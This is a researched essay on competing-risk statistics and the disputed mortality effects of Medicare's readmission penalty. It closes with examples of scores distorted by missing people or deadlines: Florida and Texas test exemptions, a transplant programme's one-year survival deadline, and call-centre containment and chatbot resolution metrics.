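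- readmission: h₁(t) = γ × h₀₁(t) × exp(β₁x)
- death without readmission: h₂(t) = γ × h₀₂(t) × exp(β₂x)
- death after readmission: h₃ = γ × h₀₃(time since readmission) × exp(β₃x)

Here x is the patient's characteristics, each β contains their weights for one event, and each h₀ is a baseline hazard. Each patient also has a number γ, called a *frailty*, which averages 1 across patients. A patient with a γ of 2 has twice the usual hazard of all three events. The frailty lets the model account for sick patients being more likely both to return and to die.

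The extra data give some information about how the two risks are related. If patients who return early also tend to die early, that suggests large differences in frailty. But we can't observe the readmissions that dead patients would have had, and the model can infer them only by assuming that a single γ works the same way in all three hazards. *The versatility of multi-state models for the analysis of longitudinal data* describes a related model and acknowledges this trade-off. Analysing only first events discards potentially informative data, but the paper's model needs two assumptions before the data can determine the answer.

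### Two groups with more deaths and fewer readmissions

Daggy and colleagues applied their model to 99,557 veterans aged 65 or older who went home from 120 Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in fiscal 2023. About 28% lived in rural areas. Over 30 days, rural veterans had a hazard of readmission 0.95 times that of urban veterans (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.999), but their hazard of death was 1.20 times as high without a readmission (1.03 to 1.40) and 1.19 times as high after one (1.03 to 1.39). Daggy and colleagues also ran a logistic regression like CMS's, which ignores deaths, and again found fewer readmissions among rural veterans. A hospital that relied on that regression alone would have missed the higher hazard of death.

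The readmission figure of 0.95 is a ratio of hazards, which compares patients who were still alive, so the extra deaths are not the obvious explanation for the lower figure. The rural veterans also did not look sicker at the start, as the VA's score for predicting death within 90 days was almost the same in both groups (84.7 and 84.8). When Daggy and colleagues left out everyone with a hospice or palliative-care consultation, the gap in deaths grew slightly, so a preference for dying at home is unlikely to explain the gap.

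Distance might explain both results. Only 18% of the rural veterans lived within a 30-minute drive of a VA medical centre, compared with 80% of the urban ones. If some patients can't get back to hospital in time, readmissions will fall and deaths will rise, and the low readmission rate will reflect poor access to care. The study wasn't designed to test this, and the difference in readmissions is small enough to be due to chance.

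The other study has a much bigger gap and is harder to interpret. In *Electrolyte abnormalities and clinical outcomes in heart failure patients*, Biswas, Qammar and colleagues (2026) used a Boston hospital's records to study heart failure patients whose sodium or potassium was abnormal in every test during their stay. Only 3.9% of them returned within 30 days of discharge, compared with 15.3% of other patients, but 15.4% of them died, compared with 7.0% of the others.

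Biswas and colleagues conclude that deaths contributed substantially to the low readmission rate but were probably not the only cause. However, deaths seem to have played a fairly small part. For the readmission rate to reach 15.3%, about three-quarters of the patients who died would have had to return within the month, whereas fewer than one in six of the other patients did.

Their regression results are also puzzling. The hazard ratio for readmission was 0.29 in the Cox model and 0.70 in the Fine-Gray model, which they take as a sign of how much the deaths mattered. But extra deaths lower the reduction factor r(t), so the group with more deaths should have a Fine-Gray ratio below its Cox ratio. The raw percentages imply a Fine-Gray ratio of about 0.24. Something other than deaths must explain the 0.70, perhaps a difference in how the two models were adjusted.

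The way Biswas and colleagues chose the group may matter more. A patient who has many blood tests is less likely to be abnormal on all of them, so the definition tends to select patients with short stays. Patients in the abnormal group stayed 5.5 days on average, against 19.9 for the rest. They also had fewer than half as many admissions for heart failure over the years of the study, which left fewer chances for readmission. The study does show a group with fewer readmissions but more deaths, but it is weak evidence that one caused the other.

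### When Cox and Fine-Gray disagree

In many studies, the choice between the two models makes almost no difference. Wang and Du (2026), in *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*, simulated trials of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. About 3.5% of untreated patients had one of these events each year, and the drug cut the underlying rate by 20% (a hazard ratio of 0.80). Deaths from other causes were the competing event, and the simulations varied how common these deaths were (0.5% to 5% a year), how the drug affected them (from halving them to increasing them by half) and how closely the two risks were correlated. Wang and Du ran each scenario 2,000 times.

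When other deaths occurred at about 1% a year, which is typical of such trials, the two models gave nearly identical results. At rates up to 2% a year, their hazard ratios usually differed by less than 0.02. The ratios differed substantially only when other deaths reached 5% a year and the drug affected those deaths very differently from the events it was meant to prevent.

Suppose the risks are independent, the trial lasts four years and the drug increases other deaths by half. The formulas above then give a Cox ratio of 0.80 however common those deaths are, but a Fine-Gray ratio of about 0.79 when other deaths run at 1% a year and 0.76 when they run at 5%. The two ratios are close when other deaths are rare because nearly everyone who hasn't had a heart attack or stroke is still alive, so the two denominators are almost the same.

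The Cox and Fine-Gray models also gave similar results in a real trial with few deaths from other causes. Wang and Du, who work for the drug company Eli Lilly, reanalysed a trial of the company's diabetes drug dulaglutide in 9,901 patients, about 1% of whom died from other causes each year. For the main outcome, the hazard ratio was 0.88 in the Cox model and 0.89 in the Fine-Gray model. The two models' estimates differed by at most 0.01 for three other outcomes.

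This is less reassuring for hospital readmission. The share of patients who die during follow-up matters more than the annual death rate, and as large a share of frail patients can die in a month as die over years in a drug trial. Under regime B, 14.7% die within 30 days without being readmitted, which would take more than three years at a death rate of 5% a year. Wang and Du warn that their conclusions may not hold for older patients or for cancer.

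### Which measure suits a treatment comparison

The usual advice, which Sørensen and colleagues repeat, is to use cause-specific hazards to study causes and the Fine-Gray model to predict patients' outcomes. Comparing treatments involves both aims. Doctors want to know what the treatment does, which is a question about causes, while patients want to know their chances, which also depend on the risk of death.

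Buzkova (2021), in *Competing risk of mortality in association studies of non-fatal events*, argues against using the Fine-Gray model to judge whether a drug or risk factor affects a non-fatal outcome. A group of 5,265 Americans aged 65 or older was followed for up to 22 years. In that time, 688 broke a hip and 3,979 died without breaking one. The rate was 11.5 fractures per 1,000 person-years when counting only the years people were alive and without a fracture. Counting the dead as still at risk nearly doubled the person-years and cut the rate to 6.4.

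Because the dead are not a random sample, this also changed the apparent effects of risk factors. Smokers had 1.66 times the cause-specific hazard of a hip fracture, but the Fine-Gray ratio was only 1.17. For diabetes the ratios were 1.19 and 0.79, so diabetes looked harmful in one analysis and protective in the other, though neither result was statistically significant. Diabetes doesn't strengthen bones, so the 0.79 more likely arises because people with diabetes die sooner and have less time in which to fall. The Fine-Gray result is a reasonable forecast of how many people will break a hip, but it is badly misleading about what diabetes does to hips. Buzkova cites a review of the 2015 medical literature in which 91% of papers using the model interpreted its results unclearly or incorrectly.

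Cause-specific hazards are also hard to compare between treatment groups. As the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán pointed out in an influential 2010 paper, the hazard on a given day is calculated only among people who have survived until then. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on day 0, but if the treatment affects who dies, the survivors on day 20 are no longer alike.

Suppose instead that half the patients under each regime are frail and are readmitted at a rate of 0.014 a day, while the other half are robust and are readmitted at 0.002, so the average at the start is still 0.008. Only frail patients die, at 0.004 a day under A and 0.012 under B, so the average death rates at the start are still 0.002 and 0.006. By day 30, frail patients make up 38% of those still alive and out of hospital under A but only 33% under B. The readmission hazards among these survivors are 0.0066 under A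 and 0.0059 under B, a ratio of 0.90. The cause-specific hazard now makes B look better as well, even though neither regime has changed any patient's own tendency to be readmitted.

With stronger correlation, the distortion can be severe. In Wang and Du's most extreme scenarios, the drug's underlying hazard ratio is always 0.80, but the Cox model gives about 0.47 when the drug increases other deaths by half and about 1.05 when it halves them. The drug therefore looks far better at preventing heart attacks and strokes when it causes more deaths from other causes, and looks useless when it prevents those deaths. The Fine-Gray model's estimates were even further from 0.80 in these scenarios.

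Beyersmann and colleagues defend the use of hazards, within limits. In a randomised trial only the treatment differs at the start, so if the two groups' hazards follow different paths over time, the treatment must have caused the difference. They accept that the hazard ratio on day 30 alone doesn't measure the treatment's direct effect on that day. They also think hazards help explain why an outcome became more or less common.

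One of their examples is the reverse of regimes A and B. In a trial of the thyroid-cancer drug vandetanib, the hazard of the cancer progressing or the patient dying was 0.46 times that in the control group, but a larger proportion of patients on the drug had side effects. Patients who stay well for longer also have longer to experience a side effect, so this proportion can rise even if the hazard of side effects doesn't change. When the manufacturer estimated that hazard for German assessors, it found no statistically significant increase.

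Some of this dispute is about terminology. Statisticians call the exact quantity that researchers want to measure the *estimand*, and its definition includes how to handle terminal events. Cox and Fine-Gray models have different estimands, so Wang and Du object to the common practice of running one as a check on the other. A disagreement between the two doesn't necessarily mean that either result is fragile, because both may be correct answers to different questions.

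Both sides of the argument over hazards accept that, in a randomised trial, a difference in the share of patients who have had an event by a given day is an effect of the treatment. Regime B therefore does cause fewer readmissions. The problem is presenting that result alone. Wang and Du recommend reporting competing events by treatment group, even without modelling them formally, and Beyersmann and colleagues want researchers to routinely translate hazards into probabilities.

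These recommendations imply that a report on any outcome that death can prevent should always give the cumulative incidence of both the outcome and death, for each group and over the same period. A reader who sees that readmissions fell from 20.7% to 19.6% under regime B while deaths before readmission rose from 5.2% to 14.7% will not mistake regime B for an improvement. If a report gives a hazard ratio for readmission, it should give one for death as well. If patients can die after being readmitted, it should also give total deaths.

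## Judging whether the readmission penalty cost lives

Among Medicare patients with heart failure, 30-day readmissions fell from 23.0% in 2006 to 21.4% in 2014, while deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2% (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*). Regime B also had fewer readmissions and more deaths, but there the causes were known. Here, researchers using much the same Medicare records disagree about whether the penalty caused any of the extra deaths. Most look for a change in April 2010, just after Congress created the programme, and in October 2012, when the first penalties took effect.

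### Evidence that deaths rose

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2018) covers 115,245 Medicare patients with heart failure at 416 hospitals in an American Heart Association registry. (Ankur Gupta, the lead author, is not Atul Gupta, the economist who rebuilt CMS's readmission measure.) After adjustment for patients' risks, 30-day readmissions fell from 20.0% before April 2010 to 18.4% after penalties began, while 30-day deaths rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. Over one year, readmissions fell from 57.2% to 56.3% and deaths rose from 31.3% to 36.3%.

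Competing risks could explain part of this fall in readmissions, but not the rise in deaths, since a readmitted patient can still die. If one in five of the extra deaths in the first 30 days replaced a readmission, those deaths would account for 0.3 points of the 1.6-point fall. Over a year, there were five extra deaths per 100 patients. If slightly fewer than one in five of them replaced a readmission, they would account for the whole 0.9-point fall.

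The registry is a weak basis for national conclusions. Khera and colleagues point out that hospitals chose whether to take part, and the sample averages fewer than three patients per hospital per month. MedPAC notes that hospice use in the sample doubled between 2010 and 2014. When Gupta and colleagues left out hospice patients, the rise in 30-day deaths was no longer statistically significant, but a smaller rise in one-year deaths remained. MedPAC also found it hard to see why a penalty for 30-day readmissions would affect deaths more over a year than over a month.

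Excluding hospice patients is not a decisive test of whether the penalty increased deaths. If more dying patients enter hospice each year, the exclusion removes a growing share of deaths, which could hide a real increase among everyone else.

Gregg Fonarow, the registry study's senior author, had already argued against the programme in a 2017 article with Konstam and Yancy, *The Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Is Associated With Fewer Readmissions, More Deaths*. MDedge's *While US heart failure readmissions fall, deaths rise* reports an estimate that as many as 5,200 extra deaths in 2014 might be related to the programme. The estimate is based on a national rise of 1.3 percentage points in the heart failure death rate since 2008. There are roughly 400,000 heart failure stays in a year, and 1.3% of that is 5,200, so the estimate appears to include the entire rise, even the part that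 came before the programme existed.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, tried to allow for the earlier trend. They divided 8.3 million hospital stays from April 2005 to March 2015 into four 30-month periods and weighted the patients so that the periods had a similar mix. Then they compared later increases in deaths with the increase between the first two periods, both before the programme.

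For heart failure, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, by 0.49 after the announcement and by a further 0.52 after penalties began. The last two increases exceeded the earlier trend by 0.22 and 0.25 points. For pneumonia, the excesses were 0.22 and 0.40 points. Deaths after heart attacks fell relative to trend after the announcement and did not change significantly after penalties began.

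Most of the excess deaths were among patients who were not readmitted. This would be expected if hospitals were keeping out people who needed to return, but also if more patients were choosing to die at home. Wadhera and colleagues repeated the analysis without hospice patients, and the increases remained. Excluding those patients tends to hide an increase, so hospice is unlikely to explain all of the excess.

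Changyu Shen, who co-wrote the study, said that if the programme was responsible, it may have caused 10,000 extra deaths in five years, according to NATAP's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018). Extending the trend between the first two periods through both later ones gives a number of roughly that size. The estimate therefore depends on whether that trend would have continued without the programme.

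### Did the trend change when the policy did?

Khera and colleagues examined 9.2 million stays from 2006 to 2014. They calculated risk-adjusted rates for each month and fitted a line whose slope could change in April 2010 and October 2012. Heart failure readmissions had been flat but clearly began to fall after the announcement, by 0.085 points a month. The slope for deaths after discharge did not change significantly at either date for heart failure, pneumonia or heart attack. Heart failure deaths had been rising since 2007, about three years before the programme.

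For heart failure, these results are closer to those of Wadhera and colleagues than the conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues estimated that heart failure deaths rose by 0.004 points a month before the announcement and by 0.010 after it. The difference is 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.015. If the trend is linear, a slope increase of 0.006 would put the average for the next 30 months 0.09 points above the old trend. An increase of 0.015, the top of the interval, would put it about 0.22 points above, the same as Wadhera and colleagues' excess. Khera and colleagues reported no significant change, but their estimate is a rise less than half as large as Wadhera and colleagues', and it is too uncertain to rule out the larger one.

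An earlier start to the rise could explain some of the gap. Suppose heart failure deaths were flat until October 2007 and then climbed by 0.007 points a month, the rate Khera and colleagues found after 2007. Wadhera and colleagues' method compares the change in average deaths after the announcement with the change before it. The later change would reflect a full period of climbing and the earlier one only half as much, so the method would show an excess of about 0.1 points even if the announcement had no effect.

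For pneumonia, the two studies do conflict. Khera and colleagues found that the slope fell slightly after the announcement. Their interval allows for an excess of at most about 0.03 points, while Wadhera and colleagues reported 0.22.

*Hospital Revisits Within 30 Days After Discharge for Medical Conditions* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2019), a later study by much of the same team, modelled monthly changes from January 2012 to October 2015 and found no significant change in deaths. This is only mildly reassuring, because the data begin almost two years after the announcement and can't show whether the trend changed then.

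### Counting from discharge or from admission

Deaths after discharge can rise without any increase in deaths overall. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 50 die on the ward and 76 of the other 950 (8.0%) die within 30 days of discharge. The next year, ten patients who would have died on the ward go home instead and die there within 30 days. That leaves 40 deaths on the ward, while 86 of the 960 patients discharged (9.0%) die within 30 days. The total is 126 deaths each year. The readmission rate would also fall slightly, because the ten patients add to the number of discharges but not to the number of readmissions.

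Something similar happened nationally. Khera and colleagues report that deaths in hospital fell between 2006 and 2014, from 4.3% to 3.5% for heart failure and from 5.3% to 4.0% for pneumonia. When they combined deaths in hospital with deaths in the 30 days after discharge, the raw rate for pneumonia stayed at about 13.2%, even though the rate after discharge had risen by one percentage point. The combined rate for heart failure rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, half as much as the rate after discharge did.

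Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital. The full paper, reprinted by NATAP, gives both sets of results. The table shows by how many percentage points each change in the death rate exceeded the change before the programme.

| Condition | 30 days from discharge: announcement | 30 days from discharge: penalties | 45 days from admission: announcement | 45 days from admission: penalties |
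|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.22 | +0.25 | +0.27 | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Pneumonia | +0.22 | +0.40 | −0.20 (not significant) | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Heart attack | −0.26 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.21 (not significant) |

The abstract reports only that penalties were not significantly associated with more deaths within 45 days of admission, and people often cite this as a null result for the whole study. This is fair for pneumonia, where the apparent harm disappears when the count starts at admission, but misleading for heart failure. The heart failure excess at the announcement is slightly larger when counted from admission, and statistically significant (P = 0.01). The excess after penalties began just misses significance (P = 0.06).

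Counting deaths from admission can hide a real increase after discharge. Wadhera and colleagues point out that deaths in hospital had been falling for a decade, which could offset such an increase. If better treatment on the ward saves ten patients while poor follow-up at home kills ten others, the total doesn't change. But better treatment on the ward also means that frailer patients survive to be discharged, so deaths after discharge can rise even when follow-up is no worse. The count from admission is the better measure of how patients as a whole did, since it doesn't change merely because a death happens after discharge instead of in hospital, but neither count is enough by itself to establish what the penalty did.

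### Sicker patients

Heart failure admissions per Medicare member fell by 14% between 2010 and 2016, according to MedPAC. The programme may have had little to do with this. In 2010, Medicare auditors began refusing to pay for some short stays they considered unnecessary, which gave hospitals a reason to treat milder cases without admitting them. If hospitals stop admitting the patients least likely to die, the death rate among those they admit will rise even if everyone gets the same care as before.

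MedPAC found that the raw death rate for heart failure, counted from admission to 30 days after discharge, rose between 2010 and 2016. The risk-adjusted rate fell, as it did for pneumonia and heart attack. Any conclusion about whether heart failure care became more or less deadly therefore depends on whether the risk adjustment is right.

Hospitals earn more when they record more diagnoses, so patients can look sicker on paper without being sicker. MedPAC accepts that this explains some of the change but argues that much of it was real. Heart failure patients in 2016 had higher risk scores based on the previous year's diagnoses, used intensive care more, and were less likely to go home without further care. MedPAC also checked heart attacks. Hospitals have little discretion over whether to admit someone with a heart attack, so these patients should have changed little, and any growing gap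 between their raw and adjusted readmission rates would point to changes in coding. The two rates stayed close together after 2010.

Another result from Khera and colleagues also suggests that admitted patients were sicker, though they don't present it that way. Heart failure deaths in hospital had been falling by 0.014 points a month, but after the announcement they fell by only 0.002, a statistically significant slowdown. A readmission penalty gives hospitals no obvious reason to let more people die during the first stay, whereas sicker patients would be more likely to die both in hospital and afterwards. But the decline in hospital deaths from heart attacks slowed in the same way, even though the mix of heart attack patients probably changed much less. Khera and colleagues also tested deaths in hospital and after discharge together and found no significant change at either date.

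Pneumonia deaths are harder to explain by how sick the patients were. Wadhera and colleagues note that hospitals increasingly recorded severe pneumonia as sepsis or respiratory failure, which would have left the pneumonia group healthier. MedPAC used a broader definition that includes patients with both sepsis and pneumonia, so this recoding moves fewer patients out of the group. Under that definition, both raw and adjusted deaths fell after 2010.

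Patients also moved between types of insurance. In Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, Atul Gupta points out that if healthier people switch to Medicare Advantage, the patients who remain in traditional Medicare, the group used in all these studies, are sicker on average.

Comparing conditions is a rough check on whether keeping patients out of hospital killed them. MedPAC found that raw readmission rates fell between 2010 and 2016 by 3.0 percentage points for heart attack, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia. If each avoided readmission carried a similar risk, heart attack patients should have been harmed most. Wadhera and colleagues found the opposite order, with the largest excess in deaths after discharge for pneumonia and none for heart attack. This argument is suggestive at best, because the heart failure and pneumonia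 patients kept out of hospital may have needed care more urgently. MedPAC also found that raw death rates rose on average for conditions outside the programme and fell on average for those inside it, the reverse of what we would expect if the penalty were killing people on a large scale.

*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* offers another reason to doubt that trends in readmissions and deaths were closely linked. By the penalty period, the death rate among Black heart attack patients was 1.52 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, while the rate among white patients was about as expected. Readmission trends in the two groups were similar, so something other than readmissions seems to have been affecting deaths. However, the confidence interval for the figure for Black patients is wide (−3.02 to −0.02).

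### Comparing hospitals with one another

National trends mix the penalty's effects with those of everything else that changed after 2010. One way around this is to check whether deaths rose more at the hospitals that cut readmissions most, as Dharmarajan and colleagues did in 2017 with Medicare records for 2008 to 2014. The Hospitalist's *Time to reexamine, reengineer HRRP?* gives the correlations between hospitals' monthly changes in readmissions and in deaths after discharge as 0.066 for heart failure, 0.067 for heart attack and 0.108 for pneumonia. All are positive, so hospitals that cut readmissions more also tended to cut deaths slightly more. The result held for deaths within 90 days too, whether counted from discharge or from admission. The researchers had a stake in the subject because they work under contract with CMS on its performance measures, but MedPAC repeated the analysis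 with data up to 2016, counting deaths from admission, and also found a correlation of 0.066 for heart failure.

A correlation of 0.066 means that changes in readmissions explain less than 0.5% of the variation in changes in deaths. That is good evidence against a strong trade-off, but it is little help in detecting a harm that all hospitals shared. If every hospital had turned away the same small share of patients who needed to return, deaths would have risen everywhere and the correlation would have been zero. Changes in the patients could also raise the correlation, since a hospital that starts admitting sicker people will probably have more readmissions and more deaths.

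To separate the penalty's effect from these other changes, Atul Gupta compared hospitals that CMS was likely to penalise with hospitals it was unlikely to penalise, before and after CMS published the formula in August 2011. He calculated each hospital's chance of a penalty from its quality and patient characteristics in 2006 and 2007. He didn't group hospitals by whether CMS had actually penalised them, because some may have avoided a penalty by changing their practices, and some penalised hospitals had just had an unlucky run of readmissions, so their rates would have improved anyway. The 2006 and 2007 data came from before either problem could arise.

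Gupta counted deaths in hospital as well as afterwards. For heart attack patients, he found that the penalty reduced the death rate by about 0.45 percentage points over 30 days and 1.3 points over a year, though the 30-day result was significant only at the 10% level. He found no meaningful effect on deaths from heart failure or pneumonia. The published version, from 2021, again reports a fall in heart attack deaths.

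Comparing hospitals more and less exposed to the penalty is the strongest design in the dispute, because audits, coding changes and the shift to Medicare Advantage affected both groups. The comparison is still valid only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the penalty. It also measures only the difference between them. If the announcement made every hospital more reluctant to readmit patients, the comparison would miss that part of the effect, whereas the national studies would include it along with everything else.

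### Did the penalty reduce readmissions at all?

If the penalty didn't change readmissions, it is unlikely to have caused deaths by keeping patients out of hospital. MedPAC concluded that the programme contributed to the fall in readmissions but could not say how much. Between 2010 and 2016, risk-adjusted readmissions fell by 2.8 percentage points for the conditions the penalty covered and by 2.2 for other conditions. The small gap could mean that the penalty did little, or that hospitals changed their care for all patients.

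Patients also kept returning to hospitals about as often as before, but hospitals readmitted fewer of them, whether or not the penalty covered their condition. MedPAC added together readmissions, observation stays of at least eight hours and emergency visits in the 30 days after discharge. For the covered conditions, the total rose by 0.3 per 100 patients, because observation stays and emergency visits increased slightly more than readmissions fell. For other conditions, it rose by 0.7 per 100.

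Gupta (2021) attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses to the penalty. In *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (2021), Ziedan and Kaestner conclude that the penalty had little effect and that most earlier studies used designs that couldn't have shown an effect. A hospital starts to pay the penalty when its readmission ratio exceeds 1. Hospitals on either side of this threshold are otherwise similar, so if the penalty drives their behaviour, the relationship between their ratios and their later readmissions should bend at 1. Ziedan and Kaestner looked for this bend and found little sign of it.

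They also doubt that hospitals could have responded much. About two-thirds of 30-day readmissions happen after the first week, when they depend more on patients and other providers than on the original hospital. In the programme's first five years, 53% of hospitals received a penalty every year and 11% never did, which meant many could predict whether they would be penalised, whatever they did.

The same method has also given a different answer. Ziedan (2017) had earlier looked for a bend in the formula and estimated that hospitals penalised for heart attack readmissions had cut them by 30%. The method depends on hospitals near the line and on exactly how the researcher draws the curves, and it would not detect a response that all hospitals made as soon as they heard about the programme. The timing suggests there may have been one. Heart failure readmissions fell almost four times as fast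 between the announcement and the first penalties as afterwards, and hospitals had a reason to act early, since the first penalties used discharges up to June 2011. But the audits of short stays began in the same year, so the timing isn't conclusive either.

### The flaw, its exploitation and the harm

CMS's rules count a patient who dies at home without returning as having no readmission. This flaw seems to matter little in practice for the conditions in the programme. Papanicolas (2020), in *Is mortality readmissions bias a concern for readmission rates*, found that ignoring differences in mortality could lead to the wrong penalty for some hospitals. However, the effect was small because death rates for these conditions are low, and it did not favour any one type of hospital. In a recent reassessment, *Assessing the Estimands and Estimates*, Jain and colleagues find that CMS's readmission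 rates may conflict with care intended to reduce deaths, but this doesn't show that hospitals acted on that incentive.

There is little evidence of exploitation. If Gupta is right, hospitals responded to the penalty, but better care made up only about half of that response. The other mechanism he studied was a change in which patients hospitals admitted. Choosing not to admit a patient can improve a hospital's score without improving the patient's health, but that is very different from benefiting from the patient's death.

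If hospitals avoided the penalty at patients' expense, the harm would most likely appear among patients they treated without readmitting. UT Southwestern's *Study challenges concerns over hospital readmission reduction practices* (2020) describes a *BMJ* study of Medicare patients from 2008 to 2016. The study found no increase in the risk of death among those who returned only to an emergency department or observation unit. The increase in heart failure deaths was among patients who had no further hospital care, and nearly half of those who died had been discharged to hospice. The records don't show why the others never came back. Some may have needed help they didn't get, but there is no evidence that hospitals discouraged them from returning to avoid a penalty.

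The studies give no good reason to think that the penalty killed heart attack patients, and it may have saved some. The evidence that it killed pneumonia patients is weak, because the extra deaths disappear when deaths are counted from admission instead of discharge. It is still unclear whether the penalty killed heart failure patients. Their death rate was already rising, they were probably getting sicker, and the best comparison between hospitals found no effect. But Wadhera and colleagues found an excess of 0.27 percentage points when the penalty was announced, which remains when deaths are counted from admission, and Khera and colleagues' estimates are too imprecise to exclude an effect of about that size. Over 30 months and roughly 800,000 heart failure stays, that excess would be about 2,000 deaths. The penalty probably didn't cause most of them, and may not have caused any, but a harm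 that small would be very hard to detect among everything else that changed in 2010.

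## Other scores that exits and deadlines distort

A score can have this flaw even when no deaths are involved. A school's results improve when weak pupils miss the test, and a chatbot's score can improve when customers give up on it. Deadlines cause a related problem, because a hospital may gain by keeping a patient alive until the day survival is measured. The evidence that people exploited the score is stronger for schools and transplants than for readmissions.

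### Pupils who miss the test

Suppose 60 of a school's 100 pupils would pass a state test. If the school finds a reason to exempt ten who would fail, 60 out of 90 pass, and the pass rate rises from 60% to 67% although nobody has learned more. The arithmetic is the same when a hospital leaves patients who died out of the denominator.

Florida introduced a statewide test in 1996, and pupils in certain special-education categories did not count towards their school's results. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, used records of individual pupils in six large counties to check whether schools exploited this. They compared each pupil across years, so changes in who attended the schools can't explain the results, and they allowed for trends over time. After testing began, schools reclassified poor and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled at significantly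 higher rates.

The reclassification was mostly in low-income schools close to failing the state's standard, which had the most to gain from dropping a low score. That makes exploitation a more likely explanation than teachers using the test to spot real learning difficulties. This pattern doesn't show whether the pupils were worse off, since special education can bring extra help as well as lower expectations.

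Florida later put more pressure on schools by letting pupils leave with a voucher if their school repeatedly received an F. *Study Shows Schools Rorting Test Results*, by the Australian advocacy group Save Our Schools, describes research comparing schools that narrowly received an F with schools that narrowly avoided one. The schools that received an F put more pupils into an exempt category for limited English, both in grade 4, when the test counted, and in grade 3, the year before.

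The same research found no such increase in the exempt special-education categories. Another Florida programme offered vouchers to every special-education pupil, so a school that reclassified a pupil as disabled risked losing the pupil and the funding. The effect on the language category also disappeared after 2002, when new rules made exempting those pupils much less useful. Schools seem to have responded to what they would gain or lose from each kind of exemption.

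In *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, Cullen and Reback studied test exemptions in Texas schools in the 1990s. They used the state's rating rules to work out which pupils' exemptions would help a school's rating, then checked whether exemption rates changed most for those pupils. They compared groups of pupils within the same school, as well as different schools and versions of the rules. They found a "moderate degree of strategic behavior", so schools did manipulate who took the test, but not enough to make the ratings meaningless.

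Accountability also seems to have improved teaching. In *Feeling the Florida Heat*, Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues combined a five-year survey of Florida's public schools with data on pupils' performance. Schools under pressure changed how they taught, and the researchers attribute a significant part of the gains in test scores to those changes. A rising pass rate can therefore result from both real learning and missing pupils, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

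### Keeping a patient alive until the deadline

US regulators have judged transplant programmes partly by the share of patients still alive a year after surgery. CMS reviews the programmes and decides whether Medicare will pay for their work, so a low survival rate can threaten a programme's income.

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2019 on the heart transplant programme at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey. Six of the 38 patients who received hearts there in 2018 died within a year, a survival rate of 84.2%, compared with 91.5% nationally. At the national rate, about three would have died. With so few patients, each death lowered the programme's survival rate by 2.6 percentage points.

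One of the patients was Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran who suffered brain damage during his transplant in September 2018 and never woke up. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the programme's director, Mark Zucker, said in a recorded meeting that the team must "keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum". A federally funded report on transplant survival was due that day. Live Science quotes Zucker explaining that if Young died too late for this report, the problem would be delayed by another six months. ProPublica later reported that Zucker also told staff not to discuss hospice care with the family until a year after the surgery.

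The two dates created different incentives. A death between 30 June and the anniversary would still have counted against one-year survival, but in a later report, whereas a death after the anniversary would not have counted.

One-year survival gives the programme a score of 1 for a patient who lives more than 365 days and 0 otherwise. Delaying a death from day 360 to day 370 therefore raises the score as much as preventing a death on day 1 and giving the patient decades more life. Delaying a death from day 100 to day 350 doesn't change the score.

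A transplant programme's survival rate creates the opposite incentive to a hospital's readmission penalty. The readmission rate can improve when a patient dies at home, whereas the survival rate improves when a patient stays alive, in whatever condition. Most patients want to live longer, so counting deaths as failures usually serves them well. But it fails them when a patient or family might choose to stop treatment and staff have a reason not to offer the choice.

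A programme's score could instead be the average number of days its patients live during the first year. An extra day would then count the same on day 100 as on day 360, so the anniversary would lose its special importance. But the score would still rise with every day that Young spent on life support, so it would need a separate check on whether staff had told families about hospice and respected their wishes.

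The recordings are direct evidence of motive, which is missing from the dispute over readmissions. But they concern one hospital, where the team's worries about the survival rate appear to have affected the care of at least four patients, and they don't show how common the practice was. If it were widespread, national records should show unusually few deaths just before the first anniversary of a transplant and unusually many just after.

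CMS later found that the hospital had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", according to ProPublica. The hospital placed Zucker on leave. Becker's ASC's *Newark Beth Israel Medical Center, cardiologist accused of negligence* reports that Young died in 2022 and that his sister sued the hospital and the cardiologist.

### Customers who leave without replying

Companies often judge automated customer service by its *containment rate*, the share of contacts that never reach a human employee. Containment saves money, but the rate includes people who give up.

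The USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) examined the US Postal Service's automated phone menu. In the first eight months of fiscal 2021, the menu "contained" 78% of calls, meaning they ended without reaching an agent. The target was 80%. Most of the contained calls ended when the caller hung up before the closing thank-you message. Some of these callers had heard what they needed and others had lost patience, but the Postal Service didn't distinguish between them.

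In the previous year's survey, nearly four in ten respondents said the menu had not resolved their issue. The true share may be higher, because the survey went to callers who reached the end of a menu path, so it would have missed many who gave up partway.

Vendors of AI agents now tend to advertise *resolution*, which sounds stricter because it implies that the customer got help. How strict it is depends largely on how vendors classify a customer who reads the answer and leaves without replying. Intercom charges $0.99 when its agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer says the answer helped and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom charges the same for both, and the documentation states that it also charges when a frustrated customer just leaves.

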